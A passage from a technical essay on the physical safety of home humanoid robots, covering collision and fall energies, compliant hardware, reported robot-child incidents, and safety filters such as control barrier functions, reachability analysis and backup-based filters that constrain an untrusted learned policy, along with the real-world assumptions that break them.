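Hitting the ground was dangerous at every speed. In 7 of 14 trials with the child dummy, the fall after the collision would probably have caused a serious head injury. The same was true in one of the three trials in which the adult dummy fell. These are worst cases, since a dummy can't take a step to regain its balance. Still, the two-mass model shows why children are at greater risk. If the robot and the person don't bounce apart, a 60 kg robot moving at 1 m/s pushes a 15 kg child to 0.8 m/s, but an 81.5 kg adult to only 0.42 m/s.

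The volunteers and dummies don't represent patients with brittle bones or fresh surgical wounds, and robots that touch patients on purpose need their own limits. Calling a robot "safe around people" is too vague if the data come from healthy adults. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) therefore recommends that any safety claim name the intended users, the task, the surroundings and the kinds of contact allowed.

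### A bump and a fall

A 30 kg robot that walks into someone at 1 m/s has a kinetic energy of $\tfrac12 \times 30 \times 1^2 = 15$ joules. If only the chest tissue deformed, a 40 kg chest would absorb up to 8.6 joules, more than five times the 1.6 joules calculated above. Soft padding and flexible joints absorb part of this energy.

If the same robot topples from standing, with its centre of mass 0.85 metres above the floor, gravity releases

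$$mgh = 30 \times 9.81 \times 0.85 \approx 250 \text{ joules},$$

about 17 times the energy of the bump. The floor and the robot's own frame absorb some of it, but a child underneath is clamped against the floor and can't recoil. A robot 1.68 metres tall that toppled stiffly, like a felled pole, would bring its head down at about 7 m/s. Weak motors don't reduce this energy, since gravity supplies it. An emergency stop that cuts power to the legs can even start the fall.

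These figures roughly match 1X's NEO, which weighs 30 kg and sometimes falls over, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers are working on softer falls, mostly to protect the robot. *SafeFall* (2025) presents a learned controller that reduced peak contact force by 68% in simulation, compared with a robot that kept trying to walk. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes soft protectors that kept a real humanoid working after slips, power cuts and trips over obstacles. Both projects judged success by damage to the robot. In *SafeFall*, the robot extends an arm to shield its head, which could hurt a child under the arm.

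### The case for a harmless body

1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, wants robots that do no damage when they bump into something by accident. "This is not an AI problem. This is a hardware problem," he says in a talk quoted in jfrick's *Tendons, Not Gears*. In an interview with Ansys, an engineering software company, he compared such contact to bumping into a colleague in an office hallway, which may be awkward but isn't dangerous. If this works, the hardware protects people even when the policy is wrong, without anyone having to predict which unfamiliar situation will arise.

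Gears can greatly increase the energy in a robot's movement without making its arm move faster. Most electric motors are fast and weak, so designers add gears that trade speed for strength, and the motor then spins many times faster than the arm. *Motor Physics* (evjang, 2024), a tutorial by a 1X employee, gives the example of a 3 kg wheel that carries 3 joules when turning at 5 radians per second. Replacing it with two 1.5 kg wheels, one driving the other through a 10:1 gear, raises the total to about 150 joules, although the output turns no faster. With a 100:1 gear, the total is 15,000 joules.

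At a given arm speed, the rotor's kinetic energy rises with the square of the gear ratio. The absolute figures are far too high for a household robot, since a real motor's rotor is much smaller than a wheel 80 centimetres across. A rotor with a moment of inertia of 0.0001 kg m², behind a 100:1 gear and with the arm turning at 5 radians per second, carries 12.5 joules, nearly eight times a limit of 1.6 joules. Behind a 10:1 gear it carries 0.125 joules, well below that limit.

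According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the robot therefore uses strong, slow motors that pull on tendons, and a polymer lattice cushions its body. Each arm can carry about 8 kg, which takes a force of 80 newtons. That is below the sustained limit for an adult's chest but above the limit for the face. Tendon drives can be gentler still. In *Investigation of Safety in Human-Robot-Interaction*, Lens and von Stryk (2012) calculated a worst-case clamping force of 25 newtons for a tendon-driven research arm that handles loads of up to 2 kg. They also warn that springy joints can store energy, which adds to the danger.

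According to NEO's product page, its hands can reach 8 m/s. Assuming a hand has an effective mass of 1 kg, the formula permits only 1.8 m/s against an unpadded chest. The hardware alone doesn't keep the energy low, so software has to limit the speed near people. 1X also reports a head injury criterion (a score calculated from the head's acceleration in an impact) of under 250. Paez-Granados and Billard use 500 as the acceptable limit, so this would be a good result, but 1X doesn't state the impact speed or whose head the test represented.

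A padded cover as soft as the chest halves the combined stiffness and raises the permissible speed by 41%. In simulations by Paez-Granados and Billard, rubber covers reduced the peak acceleration of the head by up to 82%. Reducing the robot's weight often helps little when the whole robot bumps into a child's head. The child dummy's head weighed 2.7 kg, so halving the robot's weight from 60 kg to 30 kg lowers the combined mass $\mu$ from 2.58 kg to just 2.48 kg. In the simulations, injury risk fell substantially only for robots under 10 kg. A lighter arm still makes a blow from the arm milder, and a lighter body makes a fall less severe.

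### What a soft body cannot fix

A robot carrying hot tea could scald a child without touching them, so limits on contact force don't address this hazard. A mug of tea moving at half a metre per second has less than a tenth of a joule of kinetic energy, but a quarter of a litre of tea gives off about 35,000 joules of heat as it cools from 70°C to body temperature. If the tea spilled on a child, only part of that heat would reach their skin.

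A robot that stays within its force limit can still cut someone, because a blade concentrates force on a very small area. A push of 20 newtons through a fingertip with an area of 1 cm² produces a pressure of 20 newtons per square centimetre, while the same push through two centimetres of a knife edge a hundredth of a millimetre wide produces 10,000 newtons per square centimetre. More capable hands let robots handle more objects that can do this. Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"* quotes 1X's claims that NEO's new hands can use a screwdriver and pick up a wine glass. A wine glass is dangerous mainly because it can break, however soft the robot's fingers are.

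Heavy loads add to an arm's effective mass. When a 5 kg arm carries an 8 kg load, the maximum speed at which it may strike an adult's chest falls from 0.84 m/s to 0.57 m/s. If the arm drops that load from a height of one metre, it lands with 78 joules of energy. A 30 kg robot that tumbles down a flight of stairs 2.5 metres high releases about 740 joules, in addition to the 250 joules from toppling over.

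### Reported contacts with the public

In June 2026, a video spread showing a humanoid robot, a G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree, kicking a small boy in the stomach during a martial arts show at a park in Xinjiang, China. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that the robot weighs about 32 kg, that the child was not seriously injured, and that engineers considered the robot to be working "as intended". *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) explains that moves at such shows are programmed in advance and that the boy leaned in close during a spinning kick. According to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (RT en Español, 2026), his parents said that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous.

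Both accounts suggest that a learned policy did not select the kick. A trained network may still have kept the robot balanced, but the robot performed the movement that was planned. The harm came from performing it within reach of a child, and a fence or more empty space around the robot would have prevented it.

Lim also gives the G1's kicking force as 100 newtons. This is hard to believe, because it is below even the sustained limit for an adult's abdomen. In the two-mass model, a leg with an effective mass of 3 kg striking an adult's abdomen at 4 m/s would produce nearly 700 newtons, though nobody has published the foot's actual speed.

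Lim mentions two earlier incidents. In March, a G1 performing a dance routine at a festival in Shanxi Province swung its arm and injured a child. The routine suggests programmed movements again, but the cause is not public. At an event billed as the first "Robot Olympics", a robot left its track and collided with a spectator. That sounds more like a steering or control failure, and it is unclear whether a learned policy, conventional software or a person was steering.

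## Safe sets and safety filters: guarantees around an untrusted policy

Soft hardware and low speeds reduce the harm when a robot touches someone. Control engineers also try to prevent harmful contact altogether, using a safety filter that sits between the policy and the motors. The filter checks each action the policy proposes and changes any that would take the robot out of a set of safe states. Nobody can prove much about what a large neural network will output, so the mathematical proof of safety covers the filter, a model of how the robot moves and some assumptions about the surroundings. The proof allows the policy to output anything, so it holds equally for a well-trained VLA and a random number generator, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will complete its task.

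### States from which harm is unavoidable

The state $x$ of a system is the list of numbers that its future motion depends on. For a robot near a child, it includes the positions and speeds of both. The unsafe set contains the states that count as harmful, such as those in which the robot's arm overlaps the child's body. Engineers have to specify this set themselves, and they cannot use the later mathematics to check whether they left out a harmful state.

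A safe set must exclude harmful states and every state from which harm has become unavoidable. If a robot is driving towards a child at 1 metre per second and is 10 centimetres away, it hasn't touched the child yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the collision. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which failure is inevitable.

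The exact property is forward invariance. A set $\mathcal{C}$ is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves:

$$x(0) \in \mathcal{C} \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in \mathcal{C} \text{ for all } t \ge 0 .$$

Whether the robot stays inside a set depends on its controller. A set is called controlled invariant if at least one controller can keep the system inside it, even though other policies may drive the robot out. A safety filter needs such a set, and it has to act as that controller when necessary and otherwise leave the policy alone. Papers differ in what they mean by "safe set", and some use it for all states in which nothing has gone wrong yet, which is a weaker notion.

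### How much room a robot needs to stop

The simplest safe set comes from braking. Suppose a robot moves towards a child at speed $v$, and a time $\tau$ passes between the moment when a sensor could register the child and the moment when the brakes act. During this delay the robot covers $v\tau$. It then slows down at a constant rate $a$, which takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, so it covers another $v^2/2a$. The stopping distance is

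$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 1 m/s, with $a = 2$ m/s² and $\tau = 0.2$ s, the robot needs $0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45$ metres to stop. If it carries out half a second of an action chunk without processing a new image, and no other system is checking for the child, $\tau$ is at least 0.5 s and the distance grows to at least 0.75 metres. A robot carrying tea at 0.5 m/s, with chunks that last a full second, needs 0.56 metres, which is more than the faster robot needs with the 0.2 s delay.

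The formula assumes that the speed stays constant during the delay, but the policy might be speeding up. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² for those 0.2 seconds, the robot reaches 1.4 m/s before the brakes act and needs 0.73 metres to stop instead of 0.45. The formula also assumes that the child stands still. A child walking towards the robot at speed $w$ covers $w(\tau + v/a)$ before the robot stops. With $w = 1$ m/s, that adds 0.7 metres to the original 0.45, for a total of 1.15.

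### From braking distance to barrier function

Subtracting the stopping distance from the actual gap $d$ gives

$$h(d, v) = d - v\tau - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

which is the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. As long as $h$ is positive, the robot can still stop in time, and at $h = 0$ it only just can. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the general recipe. Engineers choose an evading manoeuvre, such as hard braking or swerving, and work out how it would unfold from every state. They then define $h$ as the smallest safety margin that occurs along the way.

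In the 1940s, Nagumo proved that, for a smooth $h$ whose slope doesn't vanish at the boundary, the set where $h \ge 0$ is forward invariant exactly when $h$ is not decreasing anywhere on that boundary. A filter based on this result alone would do nothing until the last moment. A control barrier function (CBF) has to satisfy a condition that also applies further inside the set. In every state, some available action $u$ must achieve

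$$\dot h(x, u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number chosen by the engineer. (The general theory allows any increasing function of $h$ that passes through zero.) The condition lets $h$ shrink, but only in proportion to what is left. It follows that $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero. If noise pushes the robot slightly outside the set, $h$ is negative and the same condition forces it to rise, so the filter steers the robot back.

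Let $u$ be the robot's acceleration towards a child who is standing still. The gap shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed changes at rate $u$, so

$$\dot h = -v - \left(\tau + \frac{v}{a}\right)u .$$

Putting this into the CBF condition gives an upper limit on the acceleration:

$$u \le \frac{\alpha h - v}{\tau + v/a}.$$

Among all the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the action $u_\pi$ that the policy proposed:

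$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which a computer can solve in well under a millisecond. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) presented the approach with a focus on cars. With one constraint and no limits on $u$, a formula gives the solution without a solver.

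Take a gap of 0.8 metres, a speed of 1 m/s, the same $a$ and $\tau$ as before, and $\alpha = 2$ per second. Then $h = 0.8 - 0.45 = 0.35$ metres, and the limit is

$$u \le \frac{2 \times 0.35 - 1}{0.2 + 0.5} \approx -0.43 \text{ m/s}^2 .$$

If the policy proposes to speed up at 0.5 m/s², the filter makes the robot brake gently at 0.43 m/s² instead. If the policy proposed to brake at 1 m/s², the filter would leave that unchanged. At a gap of 1.2 metres the limit is +0.71 m/s², so the filter allows the original proposal. If the proposal also included a sideways movement, this filter would keep it, because the condition restricts only motion towards the child. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of program to the output of a VLA.

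The choice of $\alpha$ determines how early the filter intervenes. In the same situation, the robot must brake at 0.93 m/s² with $\alpha = 1$, while with $\alpha = 4$ it may still accelerate at 0.5 m/s² but will have to brake harder later. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes this tuning as the main advantage of CBFs over filters that typically intervene only at the edge of the safe set. Both settings are safe in theory, but a larger $\alpha$ makes the robot less timid and more dependent on its brakes and sensors.

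### When no permitted action exists

By definition, a CBF requires that some available action always meets the condition. The braking barrier satisfies this requirement. At the edge of the safe set, with $h = 0$ and $v = 1$ m/s, the robot must brake at 1.43 m/s², and it can brake at up to 2 m/s².

It would not be true of the more obvious choice $h = d$, the plain distance. Its rate of change is $-v$, which doesn't contain $u$, so the filter has nothing to adjust. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) formally requires $h$ to have relative degree one, meaning that the action appears in its first derivative. Ames and colleagues note that most safety constraints on robots don't meet this requirement as first written. One remedy, the exponential CBF, adds a condition on speed, for example $v \le 2d$, and then constrains the acceleration so that the robot respects it. This doesn't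 account for the strength of the brakes, so the engineer has to check that separately. To stay on the line $v = 2d$, the robot has to brake at $2v$, which is 2 m/s² at a speed of 1 m/s but 3 m/s² at 1.5 m/s, more than this robot can do.

Constraints can also contradict one another. Suppose someone is walking close behind the robot, so a second barrier forbids braking harder than 0.3 m/s², while the barrier for the child in front requires at least 0.43 m/s². Each barrier can be satisfied on its own, but no acceleration satisfies both, so the quadratic program has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that can rule this out in advance for systems with linear equations of motion, which a robot arm does not have.

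### Computing the largest safe set

A barrier built from hard braking excludes states in which braking would fail but swerving would work. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the best manoeuvre instead of using one an engineer picked. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a game between two players. One controls the robot, and the other controls everything the robot can't, such as a child's movements or a slippery floor. Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the unsafe set, negative inside it. The value function $V(x)$ is the smallest distance that occurs within a chosen time if the robot does its best to stay away and the opponent does its best to cause harm. At every instant, the opponent acts knowing what the robot has chosen.

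A computer finds $V$ by working backwards in short time steps $\Delta t$. It starts with $V_0 = \ell$ and repeats

$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\left\{ \ell(x),\; \max_u \min_w V_k\big(x + f(x,u,w)\,\Delta t\big) \right\},$$

where $f$ describes how the state changes under the robot's action $u$ and the opponent's move $w$. States with $V \le 0$ form the backward reachable tube, from which the opponent can force harm whatever the robot does. Everywhere else, the robot has a way to stay safe for the chosen time, and the slope of $V$ gives the right action. The calculation thus yields both a safe set and a controller for it.

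If every contact counts as harm, there may be no safe state in the worst case. In an open room, for example, a child who runs faster than the robot can always catch it, given enough time. Engineers therefore usually define the unsafe set more narrowly. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) follows ISO/TS 15066 in requiring the robot either to stand still whenever contact is possible or to keep its kinetic energy below a limit for the body part it could hit. Under either rule, a stopped robot counts as safe even if a child runs into it.

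Reachability takes a lot of computing time because the standard method stores $V$ on a grid over all the state variables, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Most earlier applications computed the tube once in advance, which took minutes or hours, and then looked up values while the robot was moving. The stored values are out of date as soon as the robot picks up something heavy or rolls onto a slippery floor.

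Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, have made the calculation fast enough to repeat during operation. Their program solves a standard problem with three state variables and 51 grid points per variable in 9 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card and 29 milliseconds on a small computer suited to robots. A problem with four variables takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable, but 220 milliseconds with 51. They acknowledge that the exponential growth remains. An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. With 31 points per variable, the grid would have about $8 \times 10^{20}$ cells, and at the same rate per cell the calculation would take more than 400,000 years.

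Bansal and colleagues describe methods that get around this by splitting some systems into smaller parts, which made exact calculations possible for a flying robot with ten state variables. Other methods train a neural network to approximate $V$. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng and Sahin, 2026) reports accurate results on test problems with up to 80 dimensions, and its filter kept a physical model car from colliding. But an approximation that is accurate on test problems can still be wrong at an untested state, and a safety proof has to cover every state. The filter was meant to avoid relying on an unverified learned model, and using a learned value function partly brings that problem back.

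### Always keeping a way out

A predictive safety filter only checks that the robot can still reach safety from where it is about to be, so it doesn't have to compute the whole safe set. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, connect the approach to model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first part and plans again. They see the filter as a way to let learning-based controllers, or people, operate systems in which mistakes are dangerous.

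*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which engineers supply a backup policy, such as "brake to a standstill", and a terminal set in which the backup can keep the robot safe indefinitely. Before the robot takes an action, the filter simulates that action followed by the backup. If the simulated robot stays out of the unsafe set throughout and ends in the terminal set, the real robot takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the backup that passed the previous check. If the first check succeeds, then by induction the robot has a backup that has passed a check at every later moment.

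Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s with 0.8 metres to go and no sensing delay. The policy again outputs an acceleration of 0.5 m/s². If the robot followed that action for half a second, it would cover 0.56 metres, reach 1.25 m/s and need another 0.39 metres to stop. The total is 0.95 metres, so the check fails. If the filter can check again after 0.1 seconds, the action and the stop together take only 0.38 metres, so the robot may accelerate until the next check. The filter can therefore allow more of the policy's actions when it commits the robot to each one for less time.

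Checking only the next moment can also make a robot more cautious than safety requires. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow corridor with a recess at the side. A faster obstacle kept passing through the corridor, and the robot's backup was to retreat into the recess. A filter that checked only whether the robot could still retreat after the next 0.1 seconds let the policy act 55% of the time, and the robot never reached its goal. The gatekeeper method looked up to ten seconds ahead for the latest moment when switching to the backup would still work. With gatekeeper, the policy acted 87.5% of the time, and the robot reached its goal after waiting in the recess for the obstacle to pass. Both filters are equally strict about safety. All such filters also depend on a good backup, because a poor one makes them block many harmless actions.

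Römer and colleagues adapted the idea to action chunks. Their filter turns a chunk into a smooth trajectory and adds a stop along the same path, so the robot slows down without swerving. It then calculates the region the robot might occupy and the region the person might reach in the same time, allowing for measurement errors and delays. For example, a person moving at up to 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 1.1 metres of their starting point after 0.7 seconds. If the two regions overlap while the robot would still be moving too fast, the robot carries out the last stop that passed the check.

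### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, one form of what aerospace engineers call run-time assurance, is cruder. It pairs the untrusted policy with a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch selects which one controls the robot. At each check, the switch uses the worst action the motors allow before the next check, rather than a prediction of what the policy will do. If that action could take the robot beyond what the simple controller can handle, the simple controller takes over.

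For a robot at 1 m/s with checks every 0.1 seconds, the worst action is to accelerate at full power, say at 2 m/s². The robot would then cover 0.11 metres, reach 1.2 m/s and need another 0.36 metres to brake, so the switch must act when the gap is 0.47 metres. The predictive filter in the same situation could wait until the gap was 0.38 metres, because it used the action the policy had proposed. But the switch works even if the policy's output is garbled or missing. The light curtain around a factory robot works the same way, with a rated stop as the simple controller.

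The four methods compare as follows. The computing times come from tests by Römer and colleagues, Weekly and Bayen, and Kim and colleagues. These tests used different problems and computers, so only large differences in time are meaningful.

| Method | What engineers must supply | What the proof guarantees | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF filter | A function $h$ whose condition some available action always meets | The state stays where $h \ge 0$ | About 0.6 ms per step for an arm |
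| Reachability | A model, and limits on the robot's actions and on disturbances | The robot can avoid harm from every state outside the tube, for the chosen time and up to grid error | 9 ms with three state variables, 220 ms with four, hopeless with 14 |
| Predictive filter | A model, a backup and a terminal set | A tested way out exists at every moment | 0.2 to 11 ms per check |
| Simplex switch | A verified simple controller and the region it can handle | The state stays in that region | One comparison per check, once the region is known |

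Engineers also combine these methods, for example by using a value function from reachability, or the smallest margin along a simulated backup, as $h$ in a CBF filter. For a home robot with many joints, CBF and predictive filters are the realistic candidates today. Reachability is more useful for simplified models, such as one that treats the robot's base as a disc on the floor.

### Building a barrier from depth images

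In the braking example, $h$ depended only on the gap to the child. A robot arm in a kitchen is surrounded by objects that nobody has measured. One approach, used by Huang and colleagues, is to wrap each obstacle in an ellipsoid and derive $h$ from the separation between ellipsoids. But an ellipsoid around a chair also includes the empty space under the seat, so the filter blocks harmless movements.

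Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, build $h$ directly from sensor data with Poisson safety functions. Depth cameras and laser scanners measure the distance to the nearest surface in many directions. A program divides the space around the arm into small cubes and marks each one as occupied or free, leaving out the robot's own body. It then solves Poisson's equation in the free space:

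$$\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial y^2} + \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial z^2} = f, \qquad h = 0 \text{ on every obstacle surface},$$

with a negative function $f$ on the right-hand side. The solution behaves like the temperature in a room that is heated evenly throughout while all its surfaces are held at zero degrees. It is positive in free space, falls smoothly to zero at each obstacle, and has no creases. The plain distance to the nearest obstacle does have a crease halfway between two obstacles, where its slope flips.

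In one dimension, we can solve the equation by hand. For a gripper moving between a wall at $x = 0$ and a bottle at $x = 1$ metre, setting $f = -2$ gives $h = x(1-x)$. If the filter controls the gripper's speed directly and $\alpha = 2$ per second, the gripper may approach the wall at no more than $2h/h'$, where $h'$ is the slope of $h$. This limit is 0.53 m/s at 20 centimetres from the wall and 0.11 m/s at 5 centimetres.

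This barrier contains no term for stopping distance because the model assumes that the arm reaches any commanded speed instantly. Braking in time therefore still depends on the motors following speed commands closely enough.

To protect the whole arm, Wilkinson and colleagues place sample points all over its surface and enlarge every obstacle by the spacing between the points, so that nothing can slip through the gaps. Each point adds a constraint to the quadratic program. When the robot grasps an object, such as a mug, the system adds points around it too, so that it counts as part of the arm. The system deletes the target object from the map before the robot picks it up, because the filter would otherwise keep the gripper from touching it.

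Finer maps take much longer to update. In a cube 2.4 metres wide, a complete update takes 6.5 milliseconds with 3-centimetre cells and 262 milliseconds with 1-centimetre cells. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore use a coarse map for the whole workspace and a fine one for the area around the task, which together take 8.5 milliseconds. On their real arm, the VLA received new images 10 times a second, the program updated $h$ 40 times a second, and the filter corrected the arm's speed 150 times a second. The filter can therefore react to a hand that enters the workspace while the robot is still carrying out an old action chunk. The proof does not establish how well such filters work with VLAs in practice.

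### The exact form of the guarantee

All these methods prove a conditional statement. Whatever actions the policy proposes, the robot never enters the unsafe set, provided that all of the following are true:

1. The unsafe set contains every state that counts as harmful. If it lists only collisions, the proof covers only collisions.
2. The robot is inside the safe set when the filter starts working.
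3. The measured positions and speeds are correct to within a stated error, and the map shows every obstacle at least as large as it really is.
4. The robot moves as its model predicts, to within a stated error. This includes how hard it can brake and how closely its motors follow commands. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, under disturbances, the robot may stray somewhat beyond the original safe set, so the unsafe set has to lie further away than that.
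5. People and objects stay within the speeds and accelerations that the engineers assumed for them.
6. In every state that the robot can reach under the filter, at least one available action satisfies all the constraints at once, and the computer finds it.
7. If the filter relies on a backup, the backup ends in a state that remains safe for as long as the robot stays there.
8. Sensing, computing and braking never take longer than the delay $\tau$ used in the calculation.
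9. Every command to the motors passes through the filter, and the sensors, computers, motors and brakes that it depends on keep working.

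## Where the guarantee's assumptions fail in real rooms

In a home, a glass door, a frying pan or a wet floor can make one of a safety filter's assumptions false without triggering an alarm. Engineers can respond to each case, usually by adding a larger margin for error, but each margin reduces the space, speed or freedom of movement the robot needs for its work.

### Obstacles missing from the map

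Many mobile robots detect obstacles with LiDAR, which times the reflections of laser pulses. Glass lets the pulses through or reflects them away from the sensor, so a closed glass door can appear on the map as free space. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) requires a map to mark every cell that contains glass as occupied ("no miss") and every empty cell as free ("no spill"). Its system finds panes in camera images and uses the frames around them to place them on the map. In recordings from nine scenes, divided into one-metre cubes, the system covered 89% of the glass within two metres of the robot, short of the 100% the proof needs, and wrongly blocked about 15 cubes at a time. A competing method, MonoGlass3D, covered 98% but wrongly blocked 290 cubes, enough in some scenes to leave the robot with little or no path.

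Depth cameras have similar trouble. In *Robo3R* (2026), a robot arm that relied on a depth camera avoided ordinary objects in all five trials, but avoided transparent or reflective objects in only two of five, and thin objects in two of five. With a neural network that reconstructs the scene's geometry, the arm avoided transparent or reflective objects in four of five trials and thin objects in all five. Five trials are very few, and nobody has proved a limit on the network's error. *TRACE* (2026) notes that depth cameras have produced sparse and unreliable measurements of cables, so a kettle's cord may be missing from the robot's map of a worktop.

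Sensors can also place an object too far away. *Depth-Aware Path Planning and Collision Avoidance for Robotic Nursing Assistants* (2026) reports tests in which LiDAR missed a bottle and two boxes and placed a chair 0.88 metres away. A depth camera detected all four objects and placed the chair at 0.75 metres. Combining sensors helps when they miss different things. Another safeguard is to treat obstacles as larger than they appear. *From Transparent Labware Segmentation to Collision Avoidance* (2026) did this for laboratory glassware, and a real arm avoided collisions in 93.3% of trials.

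If engineers know the largest possible measurement error, the filter can allow for it. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) adds this allowance to the barrier condition. The allowance limits where a robot can go in a flat. With a margin of 15 centimetres on each side, a robot 50 centimetres wide needs a gap of 80 centimetres, about the width of an interior door. Increasing the allowance doesn't always help. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) warns that very large robustness terms make the commands change drastically in response to tiny changes in the measured state.

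Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, simulated a drone that had to fly round an obstacle with an inaccurate estimate of its own state. With an ordinary CBF filter, the drone collided in 0.1% of runs, and in 17.7% when the estimation errors could be three times as large. A stricter filter, which accepts only actions that are safe for every state the drone might be in, prevented all collisions. But if the obstacle may lie slightly to the left or right, no single swerve suits both cases, so in 2–3% of runs the drone didn't get past in time. Each calculation also took 45 milliseconds instead of half a millisecond.

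Rober and colleagues therefore trained a network to set the margin for each situation. Their filter had no collisions in simulation or in ten runs with a four-legged robot, whereas the ordinary filter allowed collisions in three runs out of ten. The robot's estimate of the distance it had walked was up to 18% too low, and the team deliberately added 15 centimetres of sideways error. Using the learned margin means giving up the formal guarantee.

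A child behind a kitchen island is missing from the map too. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) acknowledges that hidden obstacles violate its sensing assumption because they can appear well inside the detection range. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) assumes that something may emerge from hidden regions and calculates how far it could get. In a test with two wheeled robots at a blind crossing, an ordinary filter reacted too late and its robot collided, while the new filter intervened before the other robot came into view.

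How much a robot must slow down near a doorway depends on the speed that engineers assume for a hidden person. If a child might walk out towards it at 1 m/s, a robot half a metre from the doorway, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², can move at no more than 0.38 m/s. The limit falls to 0.08 m/s for a child running at 2 m/s, and at 2.5 m/s the robot has to stand still. Because homes have many doorways, designers will be tempted to assume that children move slowly.

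### Held objects change the robot's shape

A filter's guarantee covers only the robot body described in its model. If the robot picks up a frying pan that reaches 40 centimetres beyond its wrist and turns the wrist at one radian per second, the pan's far edge moves at 0.4 m/s while the wrist stays in place. A filter that models only the arm could let the pan hit a child's face.

Wilkinson and colleagues add points around a held object, but these solve the problem only if they enclose all of it. So on their real arm, they start with a box somewhat larger than the object, in case it slips, and trim the box as the sensors show parts of it to be empty. Until then, the extra volume blocks harmless movements. The proof also assumes that the object stays rigidly fixed to the gripper, which is reasonable for the banana they used but not for a tea towel or a pan that pivots on its handle.

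The software deletes sensor readings within a few centimetres of the arm to keep the robot's own body off the map. This assumes that no obstacle starts out that close. If a child's hand were already resting on the arm, the software would delete those readings too. The software also deletes the target object from the map before a grasp, so if a child reaches for the same mug, part of the child's hand could disappear from the map.

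### Loads, floors and friction

On a freshly mopped floor, the same robot brakes at only 1 m/s² and needs 0.7 metres to stop from 1 m/s instead of 0.45. If the filter lets it keep that speed until it is 0.45 metres from someone, it hits them at 0.71 m/s. Carrying a full bucket also lengthens the stopping distance, even if the water doesn't slosh. Ten litres of water add 10 kg to a 30 kg robot, so the same braking force slows it at 1.5 m/s² instead of 2.

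Engineers can always assume the wettest floor and the heaviest load, but then the robot keeps 0.7 metres away from people even on dry carpet. The robot could instead measure how well it brakes and adjust its distance, but it could not measure its braking on a wet patch until it was already there.

These errors matter more when a filter has to predict the effects of contact. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested a filter that simulates the action chunk proposed by a VLA. If the simulation predicts a violation, such as pushing an object aside or tilting a carried one too far, the filter simulates 15 alternatives and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations. The filter raised the share of safe episodes in one set of tasks from 70.5% to 94.0% when its model was an exact copy of the simulated world.

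Bolla then introduced small errors into the model. A median error of 3.18 millimetres in object positions removed 70% of the safety gain in another set of tasks, but only 34% in the first. Friction errors could do more damage. When a safe alternative existed, the filter found one 82% of the time with a position error of 9.42 millimetres, but only 64–69% of the time with friction 10% too high or too low. A filter that only keeps the robot away from objects can use a margin to allow for a few millimetres of error and doesn't need a friction estimate, but a robot that has to handle the objects can't rely on that approach.

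### Corrections that come too late or do not exist

The filter of Wilkinson and colleagues corrects the arm more often than it receives a new map. Maps arrive 40 times a second, and the LiDAR completes only 20 sweeps a second. A hand moving at 2 m/s travels 5 centimetres between maps and 10 centimetres between sweeps. Running the filter faster wouldn't help, because it would reuse the same map. Either the sensors have to become faster or the margin has to grow by the distance a person can move between updates.

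Even with a perfect map, the motors may be too weak or too slow. Suppose a hand approaches a gripper at speed $w$ from a distance $d$, and the filter uses the distance itself as its barrier. To satisfy the CBF condition, the gripper must retreat at a speed of at least

$$u = w - \alpha d .$$

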